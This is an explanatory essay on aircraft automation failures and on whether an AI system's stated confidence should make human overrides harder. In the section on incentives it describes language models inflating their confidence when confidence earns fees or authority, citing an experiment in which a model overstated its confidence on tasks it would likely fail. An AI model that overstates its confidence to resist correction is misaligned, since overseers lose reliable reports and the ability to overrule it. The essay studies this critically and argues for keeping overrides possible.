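An A330 has three units that supply its flight computers with angle of attack, airspeed and other measurements. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of the units began to send brief false values, called spikes. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), concludes that the unit's processor was probably attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another. The unit sent the false angles of attack as valid data, and the crew received no fault message about them.

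To guard against this, the flight computers compared the three angles and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those strayed far from the other readings, the computers switched to a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This blocked a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through because it arrived just as the remembered value expired. If the true angle were 2° and the spike read 50°, for example, the average would be 26°, well past the angle at which an airliner's wing stalls.

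The computers responded by lowering the nose, as they should in a real stall. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the aircraft pitched to about 8° below the horizon and dropped 650 feet, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

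The autopilot had disconnected two minutes before the first pitch-down, but the command was so brief that a pilot had almost no time to override it. The crew diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airfield, and landed 50 minutes later. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for handling the fault, then redesigned the algorithm.

The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, which could plausibly be as high as one in 5 million hours. Still, the filter had worked very well for years, and peer reviews, safety analysis and simulation had all missed the flaw. Its designers had not fully considered that a faulty unit might produce spikes repeatedly.

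Data can also be corrupted inside the flight computer. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* describes an uncommanded pitch-down that left 22 people with minor injuries. Airbus then found that one version of a flight-control computer was vulnerable to solar flares, and regulators ordered that it be replaced or modified before the next flight.

### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors against one

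The A321's stall protection uses two limits on the angle of attack. When the measured angle exceeds the lower limit in manual flight, the protection activates and the stick starts to command an angle of attack. Releasing the stick commands the lower limit, and pulling it fully back commands the upper one. Both limits fall as the aircraft flies faster.

On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on Lufthansa flight 1829 froze at about 4.5° during the climb out of Bilbao. According to an interim report by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), nothing happened at first because the frozen reading was below the limit for the aircraft's angle-of-attack protection. About seven minutes later, the aircraft had gained enough speed for that limit to fall to 4.2°. The co-pilot noticed something odd in the speed display and disengaged the autopilot, and the protection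 immediately lowered the nose.

In a real approach to a stall, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle and the protection eases off. The frozen sensors couldn't register this, so the nose-down command continued. The dive also increased the aircraft's speed, which lowered the limits further. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below where the trouble had started.

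The third sensor worked throughout, but the computers used the angle from the first two whenever both were available. About a minute into the dive, the third reading differed so much from the others that the computers rejected it as faulty.

To stay level, the captain had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back, which commanded the same 4.5° that the frozen sensors showed. If the upper limit had fallen below 4.5°, the captain could not have overridden the computer this way, because even a full pull would have commanded a smaller angle than the sensors showed. *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015), issued by the European aviation safety regulator, EASA, confirms that in the worst case a full pull could not have stopped the nose from dropping.

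The crew could also disable the protection, but they had to work out how. Their handbook had no procedure for the problem, and resetting two of the computers did nothing. Technicians on the ground first suggested, by text message, turning off the third data unit, the one with the good sensor. That changed nothing either. Later, they suspected that the first two sensors had frozen, and the crew turned off the second data unit. Because the computers had already rejected the third unit, the aircraft dropped into alternate law, the backup mode with fewer protections, and flew normally. By then, the crew had been holding the stick back for nearly an hour.

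About five weeks later, Airbus and EASA issued an emergency procedure for crews to turn off two of the three data units. In 2015, EASA ordered airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors with a model that works better in bad weather. All three sensors on flight 1829 had been the same model. Airlines could still use the old model in the standby position, so an aircraft could now carry two different models, which are less likely to freeze at the same time.

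### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a repeating command

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In some manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than American rules allow, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When the angle of attack is high, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder to raise it further. MCAS was therefore a kind of override friction, meant for a pilot who was pulling too far.

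The original version used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. The unit that passes on the sensor's reading could detect a broken wire, but not a bent vane or a bad calibration. As on Qantas 72, it labelled false readings as valid.

Each time MCAS activated, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it and move the stabiliser back with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high, it activated again five seconds later. Each activation started from the stabiliser's current position, so if the pilots had only partly corrected one movement, the next one added to what was left.

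On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21° too high. *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (2019), by the Indonesian transport safety committee KNKT, lists more than 20 MCAS activations in just over five minutes. The captain countered all of them with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for more than 20 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

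The pilots also had a pair of cutout switches that disabled MCAS by turning off the stabiliser's motor. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had used them and landed safely. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew "with no prior awareness" could handle the fault, and it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for using the switches. But the crew of flight 610 was dealing with several other alerts and frequent radio calls, and neither their manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS.

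The second crash showed that the switches weren't always enough. Just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off in March 2019, its left sensor jumped to 74.5° while the right one read about 15°. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, attributes this to an impact, most likely with a bird, that broke off the sensor's vane. *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, 2020) found that the crew used the cutout switches less than 40 seconds after MCAS first activated. MCAS then activated a third time without effect, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the switches had also turned off the motor the pilots needed to move it back.

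The pilots still had a hand-turned trim wheel. Returning the stabiliser to neutral would have taken about 40 turns, and the first officer tried the wheel for about five seconds before reporting that it wasn't working. Meanwhile, the pilots pulled on the control column for two and a half minutes. They then appear to have turned the motor back on, and after two brief trim inputs, MCAS activated again. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

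The flight recorders measured the forces on the control column, and Boeing calculated the force that the trim wheel would have required:

| Flight | Control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610, last 40 seconds | Column | 65, then 82, then 93 pounds (290 to 410 newtons) |
| Ethiopian 302, motor off | Column | 94 pounds on average (420 newtons) |
| Ethiopian 302, final dive | Column | Up to 180 pounds (800 newtons) |
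| Ethiopian 302, motor off | Trim wheel | 42 to 53 pounds (190 to 240 newtons) |

The average pull on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 was more than eight times the 50 newtons that UN rules allow for overriding a car's steering assistance. Investigators who reproduced the conditions in a simulator found the pull needed from both pilots unbearable for the time required. On a Boeing test rig, participants couldn't turn the trim wheel with one hand at 340 knots, even though the rig could reproduce only about three-fifths of the flight's stabiliser error.

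The false reading also triggered a system that adjusts how heavy the column feels. That system delivered its maximum pressure from the end of the first MCAS activation until the crash. So the same error was pushing the nose down and making it harder for the pilots to pull the nose up.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes the crashes partly to faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond. The crews on both flights could stop MCAS, but only if they identified the problem among many alarms. On the Ethiopian flight, stopping it also disabled the easiest way to undo what it had already done.

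### What Boeing changed

Boeing kept MCAS, because the aircraft still needed it to meet the rules on how the controls feel, but made three main changes to it:

- The software compares both sensors and prevents MCAS from using a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5°.
- MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises past its threshold. If the pilot interrupts it with the trim switches, it may resume, but it can't exceed the total for a single activation.
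- MCAS stops before the stabiliser reaches a position where the pilots could no longer control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

The comparison would have prevented MCAS from acting in both crashes, since the sensors differed by about 21° on one flight and more than 59° on the other. It would not have detected a fault on Lufthansa 1829, where the frozen sensors read 4.2° and 4.6°. The other two changes limit the harm even when the computers can't detect a false reading, and they leave the pilots enough control to overrule the software however confident it is.

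Boeing also made it standard for every 737 MAX to warn the crew when the sensors disagree. Boeing had intended this from the start, but the warning had worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional display. The FAA also required that no foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system make safety depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

### Agreement is not independence

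Agreement between two sensors is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to fail together. When one event, such as icing, disables several parts at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose each of three sensors gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 10,000. If the sensors fail independently, any given pair will both be wrong on about one flight in 100 million. When that pair agrees against the third sensor, the odds that the pair is right are then at least 10,000 to 1. But if ice freezes both of them at a similar angle on one flight in 100,000, the odds are only about 10 to 1.

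That difference can decide whether a pilot who objects is probably right. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an objection divides the odds that the computers are right by 30. If the odds start at 10,000 to 1, the computers are still very probably right after the pilot objects. If they start at 10 to 1, the pilot is right about three times in four. A designer who assumed independence would make the override hard when most overrides were warranted.

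These figures are invented, and the real ones are hard to get. Testing sensors one at a time can't show how often they fail together. After the Lufthansa incident, the BFU began collecting airlines' flight data on how often individual sensors had frozen, to help estimate the chance of a similar incident. Without such data, nobody can check whether a vote among sensors is calibrated.

A different kind of measurement is better evidence than another sensor of the same kind. The Lufthansa crew checked their airspeed against the aircraft's pitch and engine power, using tables in their handbook, and found it correct. An aircraft holding level flight at normal cruising speed is not about to stall. The pilots therefore had good evidence that the two frozen sensors were wrong, but the protection kept acting on the sensors alone.

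### Were the protections still worth having?

The two Airbus failures killed nobody, so if the stall protection has prevented even one fatal crash, it has saved more lives than those failures took. It probably has, given the stall accidents that Niedermeier and Lambregts counted in aircraft without fly-by-wire controls, though we can't tell from their count how many crashes the protection prevented. But the Lufthansa case could have ended much worse, since EASA warned that the same fault could cause a crew to lose control.

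MCAS had much less benefit to weigh against its failures. It was designed to correct the feel of the controls in conditions that airliners rarely enter, and tests after the crashes confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without it. The original design gave this minor function enough authority to overpower the pilots, and it contributed to 346 deaths within two years of the aircraft entering service.

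The share of activations that are false is a better guide to how hard an override should be than the rate of false activations per flight hour, because a protection is inactive for almost all of those hours. If the A330 and A340 had needed their stall protection 28 times in 28 million hours, the Qantas flight would be one false activation in 29. If they had needed it only once, half of the activations would have been false. In either case, the share would be higher among activations that pilots resisted, since pilots are more likely to resist a false one.

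Making overrides easier when sensors disagreed would have helped on the 737 MAX. A second sensor contradicted the false one on both flights, and the redesigned software now disables MCAS when the two disagree. On the Qantas flight, two good units also contradicted the faulty one, but the command was so short that only better filtering could have prevented the injuries. On the Lufthansa flight, however, two sensors agreed and the computers had rejected the third. The captain was already holding the stick two-thirds of the way back, and making overrides harder when sensors agreed would have meant he had to do even more.

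## Whether a learned system's confidence can be trusted

The flight computers in those accidents followed fixed rules about which sensor readings to accept. A machine-learning system can attach a confidence score to each answer, as when a language model rates an answer 95% likely to be right. Making overrides harder as that score rises makes sense only if the system is right more often when the score is higher, and if this holds even when a person objects. There is plenty of recent evidence on the first condition and much less on the second.

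### Calibration and sensitivity

Li and Steyvers, who ran the experiment with coloured dots, distinguish calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure of sensitivity, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

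A model's calibration can be terrible even when its sensitivity is fairly good. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved mathematical problems, all in geometric analysis, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They excluded 13 that had already been solved or were faultily worded, and had the model attempt the other 87. It solved nine, or 10%, although its average estimate was 62%. But the AUC, which measures how well the estimates separated the problems it solved from those it didn't, was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The model solved three of the nine problems it had rated at 80% or more, and only three of the 61 it had rated below 70%.

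The model made these estimates before starting work, so they resemble the skill confidence of Du and colleagues' robot arm more than confidence in a finished answer. Letting the model choose the problems probably also widened the gap, because problems with high estimates will include many whose difficulty the model underestimated.

Someone who knew this record could correct the numbers, for example by reading "80% or more" as about one in three. Li and Steyvers point out that such corrections can often fix calibration after training, but improving sensitivity usually requires changes to the model's design or training. A correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence does not change the AUC.

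Sensitivity also limits how often a calibrated system can be confident enough to justify friction. With the illustrative objection rates used earlier and equal losses, friction is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds about 96.8%. Suppose a calibrated system is right 80% of the time and its confidence follows the bell-shaped distributions that Li and Steyvers assume. Only about 1% of its answers would exceed that threshold if its AUC were 0.71, compared with about half if its AUC were 0.95.

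On some tasks, some models are no more accurate when they are more confident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Recalibrating such a model would give every answer about the same confidence, so confidence could not be used to decide how hard each answer should be to override. Guessing ages is an unusual task, so this result is only weak evidence of how these models do at coding or medicine.

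### How sure language models are, and how often they are right

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. In one test, a model guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live, then gave the probability that its guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models averaged 34% confidence and the true figure was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they averaged 81% and the true figure was 92%.

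Learned systems tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It matters for overrides because people object more often to wrong answers, and wrong answers are more common on hard questions. People will therefore tend to object where the system is most overconfident, even if its average calibration is good.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on the lifespan test. Their confidence averaged 53.5% against a true figure of 54.2%, and its correlation with the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

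More recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without inside knowledge. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the baseline of guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models scored worse than the baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is not inevitable. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, a good score doesn't by itself prove that a model is well calibrated.

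If overriding an AI gets harder as its confidence rises, the accuracy of its most confident answers matters most. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six frontier models answer 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models either received only the documents that contained the answer (the "clean" condition) or had to find those documents among many irrelevant ones (the "buried" condition). OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its clean answers at 90 or more, averaging 98.5, but got 83% of them right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated on the clean answers it rated at 90 or more, but it was right on only 65% of those it rated from 80 to 89.

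Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the models' true accuracy is somewhat higher. Under the original grading, the six models gave 72% of their wrong answers in the buried condition a confidence rating of 80 or more. Provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

The result also depends on how confidence is measured. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the confidence that weaker models stated in words with the probabilities they assigned to the text of their answers. On a hard ten-choice test, stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than those probabilities. A designer who wanted overriding to get harder as the model's confidence rose would have to choose which measure to use.

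### What overconfidence does to the case for friction

Slight overconfidence can reverse the case for friction at the highest confidence levels, as in the earlier example of a system that reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time. If people again object to 2% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, 10,000 cases rated at 99% would produce these objections.

| True accuracy | Objections when the system is right | Objections when it is wrong | Share of objections that are mistaken ($q$) |
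|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 198 | 60 | 77% |
| 95% | 190 | 300 | 39% |

The system's overconfidence looks small, at four percentage points, but it makes 500 errors instead of 100, so people raise five times as many warranted objections. Making overrides hard enough to deter half of them would prevent 95 mistaken overrides and 150 warranted ones.

The same four-point gap matters much less in the middle of the scale. A true accuracy of 56% instead of 60% reduces the odds that the system is right by a factor of about 1.2, while 95% instead of 99% reduces them by a factor of about 5. If overriding the system gets harder as its confidence rises, it is therefore hardest where a given amount of overconfidence does the most damage.

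The following figures combine the same invented objection rates with the confidence and accuracy Sánchez measured for answers rated at 90 or more.

| Model and condition | Average confidence | Accuracy | $q$ if the confidence were right | $q$ from actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, clean | 98.5% | 82.9% | 69% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, buried | 98.4% | 81.4% | 67% | 13% |
| Fable 5, clean | 94.5% | 94.8% | 36% | 38% |
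| Fable 5, buried | 93.5% | 88.9% | 32% | 21% |

When the losses are equal, friction is worthwhile only if $q$ is above 50%. A rule that relied on these averages would make GPT-5.6-sol hard to override and Fable 5 easy to override, although Fable 5 was more accurate at this level of confidence. Friction based on stated confidence therefore makes a system harder to override when it overstates its confidence. The grading errors don't change this conclusion, because $q$ would be only 23% even if GPT-5.6-sol had been right 90% of the time.

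### When the person knows something the system doesn't

Perfect average calibration would not solve the problem either. Suppose a prescribing program issues 100 warnings at 80% confidence and 100 at 95%, and exactly 80 and 95 of them are right. A doctor who has also spoken to the patients doubts some of the warnings:

| Program's confidence | Warnings the doctor accepts | Warnings the doctor doubts |
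|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 of 60 right | 30 of 40 right |
| 95% | 92 of 92 right | 3 of 8 right |

Among the warnings the doctor doubts, the program's less confident ones are right 75% of the time and its more confident ones 38% of the time. This could happen if, as suggested earlier, people need a stronger reason to object to a more confident answer. If overriding became harder as confidence rose, it would then be hardest when the doctor's objections were best.

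Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that cases like this exist even when calibration is perfect. In such cases, nobody can make the best decisions by following the sensible-looking rule of trusting the system more whenever its confidence is higher. To avoid the problem, the system's confidence needs a property they call human alignment. Let $b$ be the system's confidence that something is true and $h$ the person's own confidence before seeing $b$. Alignment is perfect if

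$$P(\text{true} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{true} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'.$$

A statement should never become less likely to be true when either the person or the AI becomes more confident in it and the other's confidence doesn't fall. The prescribing program violates this condition. When the doctor is equally doubtful, the program's warning is less likely to be right at 95% confidence than at 80%.

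Their remedy is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The prescribing program would then report 38% instead of 95% for the warnings that the doctor doubted. That figure is $q$, estimated from past cases instead of assumed objection rates. The software can't calculate it until the doctor has expressed a view, so it would have to ask the doctor first and set the friction afterwards.

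In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea with 703 people playing a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile. The player then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. In three groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated. In the group with the worst alignment, the game tended to show misleading cards. For example, black cards were more likely to appear when the pile contained more red cards than the AI's confidence implied.

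When first guesses were poor, players in this group were at least 15 percentage points less likely to end up with the better colour than players in the other two groups. Calibration was the same in all three groups, so it cannot explain the difference. But the researchers varied alignment by changing the cards, not the AI, and misleading cards may also have made people harder to persuade. For a fourth group, they recalibrated the AI using data from 302 other players. This reduced the largest violation of alignment from 20 percentage points to 12, but players' final choices improved by only about 2 points.

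Alignment could also help people learn when to trust a system. If a person distinguishes four levels of their own confidence and the AI reports 13, there are 52 combinations to learn about. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment the person needs only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence. When the AI's confidence is above the threshold for their level, they should act as if the statement is true. In tests on data from two earlier studies, learning algorithms that used this structure usually beat one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was predicting people's income from census data, where higher AI confidence did not reliably mean a higher chance of the outcome. The learners were algorithms and saw the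 true outcome after every decision, which people often don't.

These thresholds offer some support for making an AI harder to override when it is more confident. With good alignment, it makes sense to give a system more weight as its confidence rises, but how much weight should also depend on how sure the person is.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found early evidence that people can make better final decisions when an AI appears more confident than it is. If people give AI advice too little weight, that could be a reason to exaggerate the confidence they are shown. But exaggerating the confidence used to set how hard the AI is to override would also make warranted overrides harder.

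### Why rewarding confidence inflates it

A system's confidence may be honest when nothing depends on it and become inflated once high confidence brings more authority. Suppose that training penalises a system by the squared error of its reported confidence, $r$, as the Brier score does. If its answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

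This is smallest when $r = p$, so honest reporting is best. Now suppose that higher confidence also makes the system harder to override, and that this is worth $b$ to it for each unit of reported confidence, perhaps because training also rewards finished tasks. The expected score becomes

$$br - (r-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

Its slope with respect to $r$ is $b - 2(r-p)$, which is zero when

$$r = p + \frac{b}{2}.$$

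The system does best by overstating its confidence by $b/2$, up to the maximum of 1. With a stake of only $b = 0.08$, a system that is 95% likely to be right does best by reporting 99%, as the overconfident system in the earlier example does.

A designer who knew $b$ could correct any report below 100% by subtracting $b/2$. With $b$ at 0.08, every answer that is at least 96% likely to be right gets a reported confidence of 100%. No correction can distinguish an answer that is 96% likely to be right, where most objections would be warranted, from one that is 99.9% likely to be right, where $q$ is about 97%.

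A sharp threshold can inflate reported confidence even more. Suppose overrides become harder at a reported confidence of 99%, and the system gains only 0.01 by reaching that threshold. It loses $0.1^2$, which is also 0.01, by overstating $p$ by 0.1, so it comes out ahead by reporting 99% for any answer that is between 89% and 99% likely to be right.

Language models respond to incentives of this kind. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a language model played an agent that earned a fee each time a user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. If it failed, it could lose the user's trust and therefore later fees. The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, but it still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

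They then used real multiple-choice mathematics questions and compared the model's confidence inside and outside the game. Its average overconfidence was about 10 percentage points outside the game and 19 inside it. Among answers it rated at 90% or more, accuracy fell from 87% to 74%, although the average stated confidence hardly changed. Sensitivity also fell, as the model was 29 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones outside the game, but only 14 points more confident inside it. The experiment is only an analogy for override friction, because the model was paid for getting work rather than for being hard to override, and the user was a mathematical rule. But both arrangements reward a system for appearing sure.

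Ordinary training may create a similar incentive even if nobody explicitly rewards confidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer assured answers, training a model on their ratings could teach it to state more confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Xie and others, who found that models trained to imitate examples tend to be well calibrated, while those trained to maximise a reward tend to be overconfident.

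Economists and computer scientists have studied ways to restore honesty. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, an ordinary scoring rule will not stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain. Boutilier proves that a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision can make honest forecasting the best strategy again. For the AI system, this would mean deducting $br$ from its score.

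But the designer has to know the stake. If $b$ is 0.08 and the designer deducts only half of it, a system that is 95% likely to be right will still report 97%, just above the threshold where friction seems worthwhile. Boutilier shows that misreporting has a limit, which depends on how uncertain the decision-maker is about the expert's interests.

According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Chen and others showed in 2014 that honest reporting is also possible when the decision-maker sometimes picks each available action at random and adjusts the scores to account for this. If overrides worked this way, even a system that reported high confidence would sometimes be easy to override.

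### Recalibrating the system or using a separate one

The strongest reply to these problems is that a designer could adjust each new confidence rating according to how accurate the system was at that level of confidence on data kept out of training. GPT-5.6-sol's 98% on Sánchez's questions would become about 82%. But if the model gives nearly every answer the same rating, recalibration removes the excessive friction without identifying which answers should be harder to override.

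A model's internal activity may provide a better signal than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, and that this information is almost unrelated to the stated confidence. Reading it and adjusting the stated confidence to match improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, which is good evidence that poor stated confidence can be improved.

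*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE, a separate system that learns where an AI's past decisions have differed from a human reviewer's. It uses this record to correct the AI's answer and confidence in similar cases. If the corrected confidence is too low, CARE sends the case to a person, whose decision is final and becomes new training data. On four datasets, covering language, vision, driving and robotics, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than other methods while still matching people's judgements. It can also keep the error rate below a chosen limit as its model changes, provided that its assumptions hold.

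CARE is a poor argument for override friction because one of its assumptions is that the human's decision is correct by definition. If the human is always right, every override is warranted and friction can only do harm. To justify friction, a designer would need an independent record of when people were wrong, such as later test results or a review panel's judgments.

CARE also assumes that past and future cases come from the same unchanging mix, which is often untrue in practice. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model's assessment of its own answers, even if informative on familiar inputs, gets worse when the inputs change. A correction learned before the change may then be wrong, just as the A330's filter failed on an unfamiliar pattern of spikes. Zhang and colleagues point out that updating the model can also invalidate an earlier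 calibration. In addition, the cases that people chose to review may differ from later ones.

Even when conditions are stable, checking a system's highest confidence ratings takes a lot of data. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is at least 99% accurate takes about 300 right answers in a row. Showing that it is at least 99.7% accurate, which is roughly the threshold if blocking a warranted override is ten times as bad as allowing a mistaken one, takes about 1,000. Measuring $q$ directly is even harder, because only cases where someone objects count. With the objection rates used above, people would object in about 2.6% of cases where the system is 99% confident and is right 99% of the time, so collecting 300 objections would take nearly 12,000 such cases.

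Making overrides harder would make those objections even rarer. If a doctor drops a justified doubt because the override form is too long, the record looks like agreement, and software trained on that record could become more confident for the wrong reason. To keep measuring how often objections are right, the designer would have to leave a random sample of high-confidence cases easy to override.

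## Whether friction stops the right overrides

The argument for scaling friction with confidence depends on two assumptions: that people often overrule machines that are right, and that friction deters those mistaken overrides at least as readily as warranted ones. Researchers have studied the first in courts, hiring offices and hospitals, but they have rarely tested the second.

### Judges and managers who overrule a better predictor

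In a large mid-Atlantic US city, an algorithm estimates how likely each defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. It recommends release or detention, and bail judges may override it for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

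A judge may override the algorithm only because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. To control for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, the researchers could use the records of more lenient judges, who released similar defendants, to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

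On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm.

This is strong evidence that mistaken overrides are common, at least in that court. But it also counts against tying friction to the algorithm's score. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so friction triggered by the score would have burdened both groups alike. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The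 worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone was arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

A court that wanted to add friction only for the worse judges would struggle to identify them. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably who beat the algorithm.

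Hiring managers seem to make similar mistakes. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs an online test and rated them green, yellow or red. Managers could hire whomever they liked, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while an applicant with a higher one went unhired. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, and the researchers found no sign that these workers were more productive while they stayed. If managers had made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

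The comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show which exceptions were mistakes. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test.

In medicine, the gap in accuracy between people and machines can be much larger. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compares the AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. If their errors were independent, then when only one of them was right, it would be the AI about 90% of the time.

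However, the study compares the AI's performance with the physicians' and doesn't measure how well physicians override the AI. A physician who saw the AI's diagnosis might reject it only after spotting a definite mistake, and those rejections could be much more reliable than the 36% suggests. But if physicians' errors are independent of the AI's, even warranted overrides would often replace one wrong diagnosis with another, because physicians would also be wrong in 64% of the cases the AI got wrong.

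### Resisting a confident accusation

People may resist a machine more when it is more confident. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people read short accounts of events such as car accidents and decide whether each was true. Each account came with a verdict, supposedly from a lie-detecting AI, on a scale from −50 (a lie) to 50 (the truth), where numbers near either end meant high confidence. Participants gave their own verdicts on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

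As the AI became more confident that someone was lying, people's ratings moved further from its own, towards believing the account. This contradicted the researchers' prediction for the accurate AI. Given one true account and one false one, the accurate AI alone would rate the true one as more truthful about 90% of the time, compared with about 76% for people who had seen its verdicts.

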